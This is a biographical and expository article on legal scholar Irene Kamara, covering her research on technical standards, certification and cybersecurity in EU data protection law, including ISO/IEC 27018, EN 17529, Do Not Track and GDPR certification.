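# Irene Kamara: from data protection standards to the EU AI Act

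## Legal training, first research in Brussels and how European standards work

Irene Kamara is a legal scholar who studies the role of technical standards in EU law, mainly in data protection and cybersecurity. Tilburg University lists Kamara as associate professor at the Tilburg Institute for Law, Technology, and Society (TILT) and as affiliated researcher at LSTS, the law and technology research group of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel (VUB). A technical standard is a set of technical requirements that a recognised standards body adopts for repeated use. Compliance is voluntary, but EU law has relied on standards for ordinary products for decades, and the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, also relies on them for the systems it treats as high-risk. Kamara examines what happens when legislators leave the details of a law to the private bodies that write standards.

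### From Athens to Brussels

Kamara trained as a lawyer in Greece, with a law degree from Democritus University of Thrace and a master's in international and European studies from the University of Piraeus. Kamara has also worked at the Legal Council of the Greek State and in Greek law offices, and has been a member of the Athens Bar Association. In an interview with Homo Digitalis, a Greek digital rights organisation, Kamara described working for several years as an attorney before the Court of Appeal in Athens and learning, among other things, how far the law in the books differs from the law on the ground.

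Kamara then took a one-year career break to study in Tilburg for TILT's master's in law and technology, which covers privacy and data protection, intellectual property, e-commerce and the regulation of new technologies. Kamara graduated cum laude, according to *Irene Kamara*, a biography published around 2015 by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications. The same biography lists two traineeships, which introduced Kamara to both subjects of the later research, standards and data protection. In 2013 Kamara worked in the legal affairs department of CEN and CENELEC, two of the organisations that write European standards, and in 2014 in the IT policy team of the European Data Protection Supervisor, the authority that oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. The topics included contractual liability, copyright and the protection of personal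 data in cloud computing.

After the master's, VUB offered Kamara a research post under Paul De Hert. According to Católica Law's *Paul De Hert*, he is a full professor at VUB, where he directs a research centre on fundamental rights, and an associated professor at TILT, where he teaches privacy and data protection law. He is also a former director of LSTS. The Vrije Universiteit Brussel's *Paul De Hert* describes him as a scholar of human rights and criminal law who spent a decade on policing, video surveillance and the international exchange of police information, so he came to data protection more through rights and state power than through technology. Kamara decided to stay in research, which led to a joint doctorate at Tilburg and VUB. Explaining the decision to Homo Digitalis, Kamara said that a researcher can reach more people than a lawyer does through clients and can work on a problem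 before it becomes a dispute, and also cited good working conditions and the quality of the research at both universities.

### How a European standard gains legal weight

Most of this work refers back to a procedure set out in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012). Suppose a company makes wooden trains for small children, and an EU law requires that such toys do not break into pieces a child could choke on. The law sets this aim but does not specify how hard a tester should pull on a wheel, or how small a piece has to be before it counts as dangerous. The toy maker needs those numbers, and in the European system they usually come from a standard.

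The process starts with the Commission, which can ask one or more of the three European standardisation organisations to write a standard in support of the law. These are CEN, CENELEC (which covers electrical engineering) and ETSI (telecommunications). The formal decision is called a standardisation request, which people in the field used to call a mandate, and it sets the deadline and what the standard must contain. Before adopting it, the Commission must consult the standardisation organisations and certain European groups that represent small firms, consumers and other interests. The draft also goes through a committee of member states.

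The organisation then has one month to say whether it accepts. Since an amendment of December 2022, only representatives of the national standardisation bodies within the organisation may decide whether to accept, whether to open the necessary work items, and whether to adopt, revise or withdraw the finished standard. Companies can still take part in the technical work, but they have no vote of their own on these decisions.

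Drafting comes next, and the Commission has little power over it and no vote on the text. It can ask to see a draft and send comments, which the organisation must take into account and answer within three months. The organisation must also keep it informed of progress. The text has to rest on consensus, which the European Union's regulation elsewhere defines as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues, not as unanimity. The organisations must also "encourage and facilitate" the participation of small firms, consumer groups and environmental and social interests. This duty does not guarantee that a consumer group can afford to send someone to the meetings for several years, or that its representative will persuade anyone.

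Once a draft is ready, the Commission and the organisation together assess whether it matches the request. If the standard also satisfies the legal requirements it aims to cover, the Commission must publish a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal without delay. A European standard that an organisation adopts at the Commission's request, for the application of EU harmonisation legislation, is a harmonised standard. (Harmonisation legislation means the laws that set common product requirements across the member states.)

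Once a harmonised standard is cited in the Official Journal, products that meet it benefit from a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities presume they meet the legal requirements the standard covers. The presumption comes from the individual product law, while Regulation 1025/2012 supplies the procedure behind it. If the standard deals with loose wheels but not paint, the toy maker still has to show by other means that its paint is safe. It may also ignore the standard and prove the safety of the whole train in its own way, though this is usually more work and carries more legal risk.

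If a member state or the European Parliament thinks a harmonised standard does not meet the requirements of the law, it can lodge a formal objection. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the standard's reference in the Official Journal. A standard whose reference is withdrawn still exists, but following it no longer creates a presumption of conformity with the law.

So the Commission controls the beginning and end of the process, and private organisations control the middle, where they set the numbers. Scholars call such arrangements co-regulation, in which the legislator sets the goals, private bodies write the detail and public authorities keep some oversight. This division of labour seems sensible for a wheel on a toy train, since engineers know more about pull tests than legislators do. It is less obviously sensible when a company has to respect somebody's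 privacy, which is roughly the subject of Kamara's research.

The procedure may soon change. On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed a new regulation that would repeal the 2012 one. Adach (2026), in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, a commentary for the open-technology group OpenForum Europe, attributes the revision partly to uncertainty about the legal status of harmonised standards and partly to the system's slow adaptation to software. The Commission expects its measures to cut the average time for developing a standard from six years to four, according to EUbusiness's *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). The proposal would set clearer deadlines, give free access to standards developed under EU law, and clarify when the Commission may fall back on common specifications, which are technical rules it adopts itself when suitable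 harmonised standards are missing. Parliament and Council have not yet adopted any of it. In early December three small-business associations were still lobbying over the text, and Small Business Standards' *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026) calls for stronger representation of small firms.

### The cloud privacy standard

Kamara's first published research was about a standard from outside this system. On 29 July 2014 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published ISO/IEC 27018, a code of practice for protecting personal data in public clouds. A public cloud is computing capacity that a provider such as Amazon or Google rents out to many customers at once. This saved customers money, but they often could not find out how a provider protected their information, or what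 would happen to it if the provider closed down or changed its terms.

ISO/IEC 27018 addresses the provider as a "PII processor". Interoperable Europe's *ISO/IEC 27018:2014* explains that a provider has this role when it handles personally identifiable information (PII) for a customer and on the customer's instructions. ISO (2014) built the standard on ISO/IEC 27002, a catalogue of information security controls, and on the privacy principles of ISO/IEC 29100. A provider that already runs a security management system can use ISO/IEC 27018 to choose the extra controls needed for personal data.

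Some of those controls are ordinary security measures. Staff with access to personal data need training and confidentiality agreements, and an independent reviewer has to examine the provider's security at planned intervals. Other controls govern how the provider deals with its customers. According to *One-Stop Cloud Compliance*, from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), a provider may not hand data to law enforcement unless the law requires it, and must help customers meet their duty to notify people after a data breach. The provider must also tell customers when the police ask for their data, disclose its use of subcontractors, and have a policy for returning, transferring or disposing of the data.

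An independent body can audit all this and issue a certificate, which is a formal statement that a product, service or process meets stated requirements. Certification is useful in the cloud because a large provider cannot let every customer inspect its data centres. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's briefing *ISO 27018 Data Protection Standards for the Cloud* (2014) suggested that auditable standards could replace individual customer audits.

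Four months after the standard was published, de Hert, Papakonstantinou and Kamara (2014) examined its strengths and weaknesses in a working paper for the Brussels Privacy Hub, a VUB research centre. Vagelis Papakonstantinou is also a data protection scholar. The three wrote a shorter overview for privacy professionals, which the IAPP introduced to its readers in *Cloud computing standard released but will it be obeyed*. A full article followed in the journal *Computer Law & Security Review* in February 2016.

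They compared the standard with the 1995 Data Protection Directive, which was then in force, and with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU institutions were still negotiating in 2014 and which has applied since 2018. They found a fair amount of overlap in substance. The standard takes over elements of the directive, including its principles on the quality of processing, such as collecting data for a specified purpose and keeping them no longer than that purpose requires. It also includes accountability, the idea that an organisation should be able to show that it complies. In the IAPP overview they treat the standard as a building block for compliance with the law.

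They thought the standard would probably be useful in two ways. It could push the industry to adopt measures that data protection law already called for, and it could make dealings between providers and clients more transparent. They did not claim that a certified provider complies with the law, and they were right not to. The standard was not a harmonised standard, because ISO and IEC are not European standardisation organisations and the Commission had urged work on a cloud standard without issuing a standardisation request. A certified cloud provider therefore did not have the toy maker's presumption of conformity. It could offer its certificate as evidence to a customer or a regulator, who remained free to find it insufficient.

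The paper also identified two main challenges for the standard in Europe. The first was vocabulary. European law uses the term "personal data", while the standard uses "PII", which comes from American usage. If the two definitions do not cover exactly the same information, a provider can apply every control correctly and still leave out data that the law protects. The second was scope, because the standard covers cloud providers only as processors. In European law a processor acts on behalf of a controller, the party that decides why and how to use the data, and the 1995 directive placed most of its duties on the controller. A provider that starts to analyse its customers' data for its own purposes becomes a controller for that use, and the standard then offers little help. This second gap seems more serious because it leaves out the situation in which customers have most to worry about,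 whereas a table of equivalent terms could largely fix the first.

Löhe and Blind (2016), in *Regulation and standardization of data protection in cloud computing*, agreed that the standard's writers had paid close attention to the legal framework. They also argued that the standard could in turn influence lawmaking on the same subject. If so, a gap in such a standard matters more than its voluntary status suggests, because legislators may later borrow from it.

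In 2014 it was unclear whether providers would adopt the standard, as the overview noted. *The cloud computing standard ISO/IEC 27018 through the lens of the EU* (De Hert, Papakonstantinou and Kamara, 2016) examined uptake one year after the standard was published. Microsoft's cloud platform Azure obtained certification in February 2015 and the file-storage company Dropbox three months later, according to *Technical Standards Open New Avenue to EU Data Protection Compliance* (2015), an article in the law firm newsletter WSGR Data Advisor. The article also pointed to gaps in how the standard deals with subcontractors and data transfers. Adoption by two large, well-known companies within a year is a respectable start for a voluntary standard, but it is little evidence of whether smaller providers, for whom an audit costs relatively more, would follow, and it doesn't show whether anyone's data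 became safer.

ISO withdrew the 2014 text of the standard in January 2019, when a new edition was ready, and that edition became a European standard in 2020 (ISO, 2020). Besides European adoption, a presumption of conformity would require a request from the Commission and a citation in the Official Journal.

### Certifying security products

Kamara's other early project in Brussels, CRISP, dealt with certification directly. It ran from April 2014 to March 2017 with EU research funding and aimed to design a better way to evaluate security products, including surveillance and screening equipment. Kamara (2015) presented the project in *Raising Trust in Security Products and Systems through Standardisation and Certification*, a talk at the ITU conference in Barcelona where Löhe and Blind also spoke about the cloud standard. The talk started from public mistrust over data leaks, automated profiling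 and surveillance, which existing certificates did little to reduce.

The project team had surveyed both sides of the market, with 75 respondents from 23 European countries on the supply side (certifiers, standards bodies, the security industry) and 50 from 14 countries on the demand side (buyers, operators, civil society groups). Respondents on the demand side complained that the differences between certification schemes were unclear, that nobody could tell what a label guaranteed, and that quality varied from country to country. When asked what they needed, 75% wanted certification to ensure quality and performance, and 60.7% wanted schemes to be transparent about what they evaluate. These percentages may be based on few answers, since only 28 people answered the question about complaints and the figures on needs would match 21 and 17 people out of 28.

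Kamara recommended that evaluators consider a product's effect on freedoms and rights as well as its technical reliability, that certification bodies be independent, and that more kinds of stakeholder have a say. Kamara also wanted faster certification and faster development of standards, which may be hard to combine with wider participation because consulting more people takes time. CRISP turned the first recommendation into a method that scores a product on security, trust, efficiency and "freedom infringement". CORDIS, the EU's research results service, considers the CEN Workshop Agreement that sets out this method the project's most important contribution. Such an agreement ranks below a full European standard, but it is still published by a standards body, in this case the one where Kamara had been a trainee in 2013.

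## Doctoral research on standards and data protection law, 2016 to 2025

According to Tilburg University, Kamara worked on the joint doctorate from October 2016 until 21 June 2021. Eleni Kosta, Kees Stuurman and Paul De Hert supervised it (Tilburg University, *PhD Defense I. Kamara LLM*). Kosta is a professor of technology law and human rights. Stuurman wrote a paper with Kamara in 2016 on standards for the Internet of Things (everyday devices that collect and exchange data).

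During the doctorate, Kamara told Homo Digitalis that the research concerned the data protection rules in technical standards, which few people notice because EU legislation is more visible. Some of these rules translate legal requirements into technical controls, and others require more of companies than the letter of the law does. Kamara wanted to know how far such rules can help protect a fundamental right, and where they stop being suitable for that purpose.

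### The gap in a technology-neutral law

The GDPR is technology-neutral, meaning its protection should not depend on the technique a company uses to process data. Kamara (2017), in *Co-regulation in EU personal data protection*, uses anonymisation to explain why. If the law endorsed one anonymisation technique, that technique would eventually become outdated, and a company could comply with the law without protecting anyone until legislators amended it. A ban on a technique that was vulnerable to attack would become unnecessary once engineers had fixed the weakness.

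But the GDPR also contains duties about how technology should work. Article 25 requires data protection by design, so a controller has to build in safeguards when it chooses its means of processing. The article mentions pseudonymisation (replacing names and other direct identifiers with codes) as an example, without prescribing a particular technique. Article 20 gives people a right to receive their data in a machine-readable format and take them to another service, but it doesn't prescribe a particular format. In 2012 the Commission proposed that it could specify the format itself, but the final text doesn't give it that power.

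Kamara concludes that the law needs a more detailed supplement, and that technical standards can provide it because they can be specific to a technology and are, in principle, quicker to write than legislation. Standards could also help with enforcement. Data protection authorities often lack the staff to check every organisation that processes data, and a standard that is in line with the law could give their inspectors a first point of reference.

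The argument shows that developers need more detail than the GDPR gives them. It is less clear that standards bodies should provide it, since regulators can issue guidance and industries can write codes of conduct. Kamara treats standards as one instrument among several, which seems right, but the case for standards then depends on what they can do that guidance and codes cannot.

### Self-regulation, co-regulation and the 2015 request

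In the same article, Kamara classifies ordinary European standards as collective self-regulation. She draws on the legal scholar Julia Black, who describes self-regulation as a group making rules for itself and for others who accept its authority. A CEN committee on air quality fits this description because any organisation may follow its standard, including those not represented on the committee.

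When the Commission requests a standard, Kamara counts it as co-regulation instead, because the Commission starts the work and its officials may observe the committee's meetings. The distinction matters because industry tends to write more lenient rules than governments do, often without the people whose rights are at stake. Kamara therefore wants public oversight that checks whether a standard serves its purpose without limiting the independence of the standards body. These aims can conflict when a committee writes a weak standard, because the Commission can't strengthen it without overriding the committee. The article leaves open what should happen then.

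The test case is M/530, a standardisation request from January 2015. It came from the Commission's home affairs department, and CEN and CENELEC accepted it the same month, according to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The Commission wanted one or more standards on managing privacy during the design and production of security technologies, and guidance for manufacturers on applying them. Kamara calls M/530 the first request based on the fundamental right to the protection of personal data. An earlier request on radio-frequency tags could include privacy, but only as a side issue.

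The request also addressed a problem that Kamara describes as a paradox. A shop that installs surveillance cameras is the controller, so it has the legal duty of data protection by design, but it cannot redesign the cameras. The manufacturer can, but the GDPR does not place this duty on it because it does not process the footage. A standard could address the manufacturer directly, and the manufacturer could then use it to show customers how it had taken data protection into account. Guidance for controllers would not be enough here, so the paradox is a better argument for standards than technology neutrality alone, although it still relies on customers caring enough to ask about data protection.

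Kamara had three criticisms of the request. It used "privacy" and "data protection" interchangeably, although the EU Charter treats them as separate rights and only data protection by design is a legal obligation. It also dates from the GDPR negotiations, so it refers to both the 1995 directive and a draft of its replacement. The most serious criticism was that the concept of privacy by design was still too unsettled to standardise, which could make the results poor or hard for others to accept.

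### The standard that followed

The main result was EN 17529, *Data protection and privacy by design and by default*. CEN-CENELEC's *Discover new EN 17529 on data protection and privacy by design* (2022) presents it as an example of European standards addressing European values. CEN approved the text in December 2021 and published it in May 2022, more than seven years after the request, whereas the GDPR took a little over four years from proposal to adoption. This was the first test in data protection of the claim that standards are usually faster than laws, and the result counts against that claim, although one slow standard does not refute it. The delay is consistent with Kamara's view that the concept was not ready.

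According to the preview in iTeh Standards' *Data protection and privacy by design and by default* (2022), one part of the 62-page document covers the manufacturer's development process, from preparation and design to release and later improvement. Another lists capabilities that a product may need so that its user can comply with the law, such as giving people a copy of their data, erasing data, limiting how long the product stores them, and handling consent from children. The manufacturer then determines a "level of achievement" for its product and publishes a self-declaration.

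The drafters fixed some of the problems in the request. The standard's title covers both data protection and privacy, an annex relates its requirements to Article 25 of the GDPR, and it applies to all sectors, whereas the request focused on the security industry. iTeh Standards' *M/530* also lists technical reports on video surveillance and on biometric access control, including facial recognition, but these contain only recommendations.

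EN 17529 is a partial solution for the shop with the cameras. The shop can ask manufacturers for a declaration of conformity with the standard and compare their products. But each manufacturer assesses its own product, and the GDPR gives the shop no presumption of conformity for buying one that meets the standard. A revision that began in April 2026 may help with the self-assessment problem. DIN's *Data protection and privacy by design and by default*, the German standards body's description of the project, says that the new version should accurately reflect all relevant GDPR requirements and serve as the basis for a certification scheme. Certification would bring in an outside assessor. The stated aim also suggests that the committee thinks the 2022 text could reflect the law better.

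### What standards can do for a law

Kamara's dissertation, *Data Protection Standardisation* (2021), goes beyond this single request and classifies the functions that standards can have in data protection law. One function comes before a law is adopted, when a standard can inform legislators, and several come after. Kamara's example of the first is the reform of the ePrivacy Directive, the EU law on cookies and the confidentiality of electronic communications.

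Once a law is adopted, some standards help the organisations it regulates. The GDPR, for example, requires security measures "appropriate" to the risk, and a standard can specify which measures suit particular circumstances, such as those of a hospital that stores patient records. Other standards, which Kamara calls "meta-rules", support mechanisms that the law itself sets up. The main example is certification. If certifiers in different countries apply different requirements, people will struggle to recognise the resulting seals, which will then do little for transparency. Common standards can reduce that fragmentation.

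Standards can also give the people whom the law protects a technical means of expressing what they want. This function has the clearest promise for individuals but the worst record so far.

### Do Not Track

Kamara and Kosta (2016), in *Do Not Track initiatives*, studied a proposal to let users state once whether they wanted advertisers to track them, with companies respecting the answer. Do Not Track began in the United States, and the European Commission later endorsed it. Advertising companies follow people across websites with cookies, invisible page elements called web beacons, and "fingerprints" of their browsers or devices. Users often don't know about the tracking, and those who do have little control over it.

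The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, worked out the technical details of Do Not Track. *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)* (Fielding and Singer, 2019) specifies that the browser adds a short field to each request it sends to a website. A value of 1 means the user prefers not to be tracked, and 0 means the user allows it. A browser may send either value only if the user has made a deliberate choice, so an ordinary browser could not switch the signal on by default. The website can reply with its own tracking status and ask the user for an exception.

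The specification doesn't set out what a website must do after receiving a 1, which Fielding and Singer left to separate rules. They acknowledge that a user's preference doesn't guarantee that every recipient will comply, since some sites depend on tracking. In January 2019 the W3C group ended its work because too few companies had adopted the system and there was no sign that more would.

By then the GDPR had applied for about eight months. One of its provisions, which seems made for such a signal, lets people object to the processing of their data "by automated means using technical specifications". Kamara's 2017 article named Do Not Track as a relevant specification. (The article cites the provision as Article 22(5), but it is Article 21(5) in the final text. Kamara's slides for a September 2017 workshop, *Interplay between standardisation and the General Data Protection Regulation*, correctly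 cite Article 21.) The law had left room for a standard and one was being developed, but websites could in practice ignore the signal, and the project failed.

Kamara concludes in the dissertation that, without technical or legal enforcement, a standard of this kind can communicate people's preferences but cannot guarantee that anyone respects them. The people it should empower still depend on companies choosing to cooperate. Do Not Track supports this conclusion well, but it is a single case, and the companies had an unusually strong financial reason to refuse.

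The EU has since considered making such signals binding. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a new Article 88b of the GDPR in its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to digital laws. The article would have required controllers to accept machine-readable choices about consent, and to respect them once harmonised standards were available, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. In June 2026 Dachwitz reported that the Council, which represents the member states, wanted to delete the article after intensive lobbying (*Deutschland und Google wollen Cookie-Banner retten*, 2026). The Council agreed its position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), and the text contains no duty concerning browser signals, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026). Parliament will probably settle its position in February 2027 and could still try to restore the duty.

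The Commission's version would have met Kamara's objection about voluntariness, but people could not have relied on it until the standards were ready. EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, argued in March that the legislation itself should specify what a signal means, where it applies and how a user withdraws it, and that signals should be binding from the start. Given how long EN 17529 took, the concern about delay is reasonable. But such a law would need to be more technical than the GDPR usually is, which would bring back some of the problems that technology neutrality was meant to avoid.

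### How much a law depends on standards

Kamara also distinguishes standards that facilitate a legal goal from standards that enable it. A facilitating standard is useful, but organisations could reach the goal without it. For instance, a company can write a clear privacy notice without a standard, even if a common template would save it some work. An enabling standard is necessary to reach the goal. Kamara finds these mainly where a duty has a strong technical component, such as encryption or pseudonymisation.

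The distinction helps show where private standard-setting deserves the most scrutiny. Companies can disregard a poor facilitating standard and comply in another way, but a poor enabling standard may keep the legal duty itself from working properly, and whoever wrote it has in effect decided how much protection people get. In practice the two types probably overlap, because a standard that is merely useful to a large company with its own engineers may be necessary for a small one.

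### Where the limits lie

Standards deal with things such as products and systems, while data protection law deals with the processing of personal data. Kamara warns that a standard may therefore regulate only peripheral parts of a processing operation. A shop's camera may delete its recordings on schedule and restrict access to them, but no design feature can settle whether the shop had a good enough reason to film its customers. In the 2017 slides, Kamara also cautioned standards experts that data protection is not only about data security. The caution was warranted because security is the part that engineers can most easily standardise.

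Another problem is how standards are made. Unlike laws, which pass through elected institutions, standards come from committees whose members may not represent the people affected. Kamara examines whether outsiders can follow the committees' work, whether affected groups can take part, and whether people can obtain the finished standard. The full text of EN 17529, for example, is for sale, so someone who wants to know exactly what a camera manufacturer has declared may have to pay for it.

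Standards can also transfer public power to private organisations. A standard is formally voluntary, but it can become mandatory in practice, for example if large customers refuse to buy anything that does not follow it. The private organisation that developed it then decides much of what the law requires. According to Kamara, how much power the organisation has depends on how it develops the standard, how EU law incorporates the result, and the type of data protection act involved.

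These concerns conflict. Do Not Track failed partly because it was voluntary, which is a reason to make standards binding. But a binding standard gives more power to the committee that writes it, so weaknesses in the committee's procedure matter more. Legislators could reduce the conflict by deciding the important questions themselves, such as whether a website must respect a refusal, and leaving only the format of the signal to engineers. This fits Kamara's position in the 2017 article that standards are not law and cannot replace it. Such a division is harder to apply to data protection by design, where technical choices are hard to separate from choices about people's rights.

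### The handbook and the 2025 book

Between the dissertation and the book, Kamara was assistant editor of the *Research Handbook on EU Data Protection Law* (Kosta and Leenes, 2022), which has 23 chapters on subjects from consent to automated decisions in the courts. She wrote the introduction with the two editors, Kosta and Ronald Leenes. Leenes is a professor at TILT who works on regulation by technology. Kamara also wrote a chapter with Laura Drechsler on "essential equivalence", the test of whether a country outside the EU protects personal data well enough to receive them. The chapter considers the test after *Schrems II*, the 2020 judgment in which the EU's Court of Justice struck down an arrangement for transfers to the United States.

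*Standardizing Personal Data Protection* (Kamara, 2025) returns to international transfers as one of three case studies, alongside data protection by design and online tracking. Oxford University Press published the book in April 2025 and describes it as the first on the role of technical standards in protecting people's data. The book keeps the dissertation's three groups of standards for laws already in force, but now calls those for regulated organisations standards "for legal compliance".

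The book has a wider range than the 2017 article. It traces the development of data protection standards around the world, and one chapter draws lessons from two American laws, California's Consumer Privacy Act and the federal law on children's online privacy. Another chapter covers procedural legitimacy. Kamara also uses legal pluralism, the theory that several systems of rules can operate in one society and that the state does not make all of them. On this view, standardisation is a partly independent system with its own procedures, which EU law can use and constrain but does not fully control. This view fits the evidence better than treating standards as technical annexes to legislation, because neither Do Not Track nor the 2014 cloud privacy standard began with a Commission request.

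Marco Almada, who contributed a chapter to the 2022 handbook, reviewed the book in the *European Data Protection Law Review*. He praised its precise analysis of the law and found it equally valuable as a guide to further research. He wrote that any book can cover only so much, and considered it a strength that readers can pursue critical questions within this one's framework.

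## Certification and cybersecurity work, 2017 to 2024

Certification was the main example of what Kamara called meta-rules in the dissertation, and Kamara also worked on certification for EU institutions during the doctorate. Articles 42 and 43 of the GDPR created an official system of data protection certificates. They name the actors and set some of the procedure, but they left many practical questions open for regulators and certifiers.

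### How GDPR certification works

GDPR certification is voluntary. An organisation chooses one or more processing operations to certify, such as a shop's use of surveillance cameras, and either the national data protection authority or a private certification body checks them against a list of criteria. A private body first needs accreditation, which is official confirmation that it is competent to certify. Depending on the country, accreditation comes from the data protection authority, the national accreditation body (which checks certifiers and laboratories in many industries), or both.

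The criteria also need approval. According to the Tilburg Institute for Law, Technology and Society's *EC study on Article 42/43 GDPR*, a private certification body or another third party can draft them and submit them to the authorities. A national authority can approve criteria for its own country, but a Europe-wide scheme needs approval from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings the national authorities together.

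Kamara and Jelena Burnik of Slovenia's data protection authority were the two experts who supported ENISA's *Recommendations on European Data Protection Certification* (2017), an early guide to this system. The report distinguishes certification, which only an independent third party can grant, from a company's assessment of itself and a controller's assessment of a processor it works with. The self-declarations that manufacturers make under EN 17529 are therefore not GDPR certificates.

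A certificate shows that an independent body examined particular operations and found that they met the approved criteria. It lasts at most three years, and the holder can renew it. It doesn't show that the organisation complies with the GDPR in everything it does, nor does it reduce the organisation's legal responsibility, as the German consultancy DATUREX's *Art. 42 GDPR Certification* explains. If the shop's certificate covers only data security, for instance, nobody has assessed the shop's other duties. An authority can take the certificate into account and still find a violation.

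The system also falls short of an aim stated in the GDPR's preamble, that certificates should let people "quickly assess the level of data protection of relevant products and services". Only controllers and processors can apply, and only for processing operations. A camera manufacturer is usually neither, so it cannot get a GDPR certificate for its camera, and a shop owner comparing cameras gets little help.

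ENISA also warned of "function creep" among data protection authorities. An authority can approve a scheme's criteria, certify a company under it and later have to investigate the same company. Private certifiers avoid this problem, but the companies they assess are their clients. In the IAPP article *4 GDPR-certification myths dispelled*, Kamara noted that this relationship was a particular source of scepticism about the new system. Both kinds of certifier therefore have some reason to be lenient, which makes public criteria and outside supervision more important.

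Kamara and De Hert analysed the regime in *Data Protection Certification in the EU* (2018), a chapter linked to the CRISP project. They describe the background to data protection certification and the drafting of the GDPR, examine the legal provisions, and consider what should happen once the regulation applies. EU policymakers had discussed seals for over a decade, mainly because they expected them to increase consumer trust and encourage transparency and compliance.

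The chapter treats certification as co-regulation. This description fits GDPR certificates better than the cloud certificates Kamara and De Hert studied earlier, because a public authority must approve the GDPR criteria. Consumer trust is a doubtful aim for certification, since a weak seal can increase it as easily as a strict one.

### The study for the Commission

In February 2017 the Commission's justice department invited proposals for a study of Articles 42 and 43. It chose a consortium of TILT, the Dutch research organisation TNO and the consultancy CIVIC Consulting. Leenes and Kamara led the six-person research team, which began work in July. The Commission published the official copy, *Study on Data Protection Certification Mechanisms*, on 12 March 2019, with separate annexes. The law firm Hunton called the 255-page report long-awaited.

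The team first scanned the market and identified 117 certification schemes, some devoted to data protection and others to related subjects such as cybersecurity. It then selected 15 for case studies, including Japan's PrivacyMark, a French label for secure digital storage and an American scheme for children's online privacy. For each, it looked at what the scheme covered, where its rules came from, and how it handled matters such as monitoring, sanctions and complaints. The team also surveyed the market about standards and certificates, collected the views of data protection authorities and accreditation bodies, and held two workshops in 2018.

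The team chose the 15 schemes to cover as many models as possible, so they were not a representative sample. Its finding that the market was diverse partly reflects that choice, as the Tilburg Institute for Law, Technology and Society acknowledges. The team also favored schemes that had operated for several years. This was sensible for finding good practice, but it left out schemes that had failed early and might have shown why certification isn't widely adopted.

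Many existing certificates fell outside the scope of Article 42 of the GDPR, which covers specific processing operations. Some certified a company's management system, meaning its general policies and procedures. A company could therefore hold a respected security certificate based on an ISO standard without having GDPR certification.

The team considered several ways to connect the two systems. GDPR schemes could build on ISO certificates or address subjects that ISO had not yet covered, such as genetics and children. ISO could also add GDPR provisions to its standards when it revised them every five years. This could reach companies that already use ISO standards, but it would depend on international committees that are not obliged to follow EU law.

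Kamara, Leenes and colleagues (2019) also warned, in *Data Protection Certification Mechanisms*, that different national accreditation models could lead to different auditing methods and make it harder for certificates from one country to be recognized in another. This was a realistic worry, since buyers of security products had already complained in the CRISP survey that the quality of certification varied between countries. The general standard for certification bodies does not ensure that an auditor understands privacy law. The GDPR therefore calls for additional requirements, which the team interpreted as covering data protection expertise, auditing competence, and integrity.

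The surveys also found that companies often did not know which standards were available, and many more relevant standards existed than the market recognised. Businesses and industry associations seemed to prefer European and international standards to national ones, and the team recommended that the EU concentrate on those levels. Whether companies adopted standards and certificates depended on cost, quality, reputation and endorsement by public authorities. The proposed remedies included training, information campaigns, new standards to support certification and, possibly, penalties.

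Lack of information is probably the easiest of these obstacles to remove. A small firm that knows about a certificate may still decide it costs too much, particularly when the certificate leaves the firm's legal responsibility unchanged. Article 42 requires authorities to take small firms' needs into account, according to GDPR.eu's *Art. 42 GDPR Certification*, but this doesn't determine who pays for the audit.

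The study also covered certificates for sending personal data outside the EU. Under the GDPR, an organisation abroad can use an approved certificate to show that it has appropriate safeguards. The team found the Cross-Border Privacy Rules of APEC, a group of Pacific economies, a useful example of how to organise oversight, but the rules' substantive criteria and remedies for individuals did not fully meet the GDPR's conditions. Kamara and colleagues listed what a transfer certificate would need, including complaint procedures, continued monitoring and a contract between the certifier and the certified organisation. These requirements matter because a European authority may have little direct power over the recipient.

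Progress after 2016 was slower than expected, as Kamara wrote in the IAPP article. The EDPB published its final guidance on certification and accreditation only in June 2019, about a year after the GDPR began to apply.

### The move into cybersecurity

Kamara's work on certification led to work on cybersecurity. ENISA ran its 2017 project alongside its work on cybersecurity certification so that it could later compare the two fields. The Commission study also examined the proposed Cybersecurity Act for lessons. The Act would create a European framework for certifying digital products and services.

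*Harmonised Standards & Empirically Informed Regulation* (Kamara, 2025) lists Kamara's professional activities, including studies on standards and certification for ENISA and the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre. From 2020 to 2024, Kamara was an invited member of the committee on cybersecurity and privacy at NEN, the Dutch standards institute. NEN had earlier given the Commission study's researchers access to technical standards.

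NEN nominated Kamara for the 2021 Standards+Innovation Award of CEN and CENELEC, and she won in the category for individual researchers. According to LSTS, the award recognises people who successfully bring research results into standardisation. Kamara had done this with the CEN Workshop Agreement from CRISP. She was studying organisations that had given her a committee seat and a prize, but she still asked publicly whether their system was suitable for cybersecurity law.

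Kamara also became assistant professor of cybercrime law and human rights at TILT, a post she still held in 2025. Her research there focuses particularly on cyberviolence, including cyberstalking, bullying and image-based abuse, according to a speaker biography for the CPDP conferences on privacy and data protection.

### Standards for the Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act sets cybersecurity requirements for products with digital elements, such as operating systems, fitness trackers and connected toys. Kamara's article *European cybersecurity standardisation* appeared in May 2024, after the EU institutions had reached a political agreement on the act but before they formally adopted it. The article examines whether the European standardisation system is suited to the role the act gives it.

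Kamara first defines cyber resilience broadly, as an organisation's preparedness for cyberattacks and its ability to recover from them. EU policy had begun to combine measures for dealing with incidents and preventing them, and product security rules can help with prevention.

The act relies on harmonised standards, with the usual presumption of conformity, to make those rules workable. The maker of a talking doll will therefore probably look to a standard for security measures, as the maker of a wooden train does for pull tests. If the standard is weak, many dolls may be insecure even though their makers followed it.

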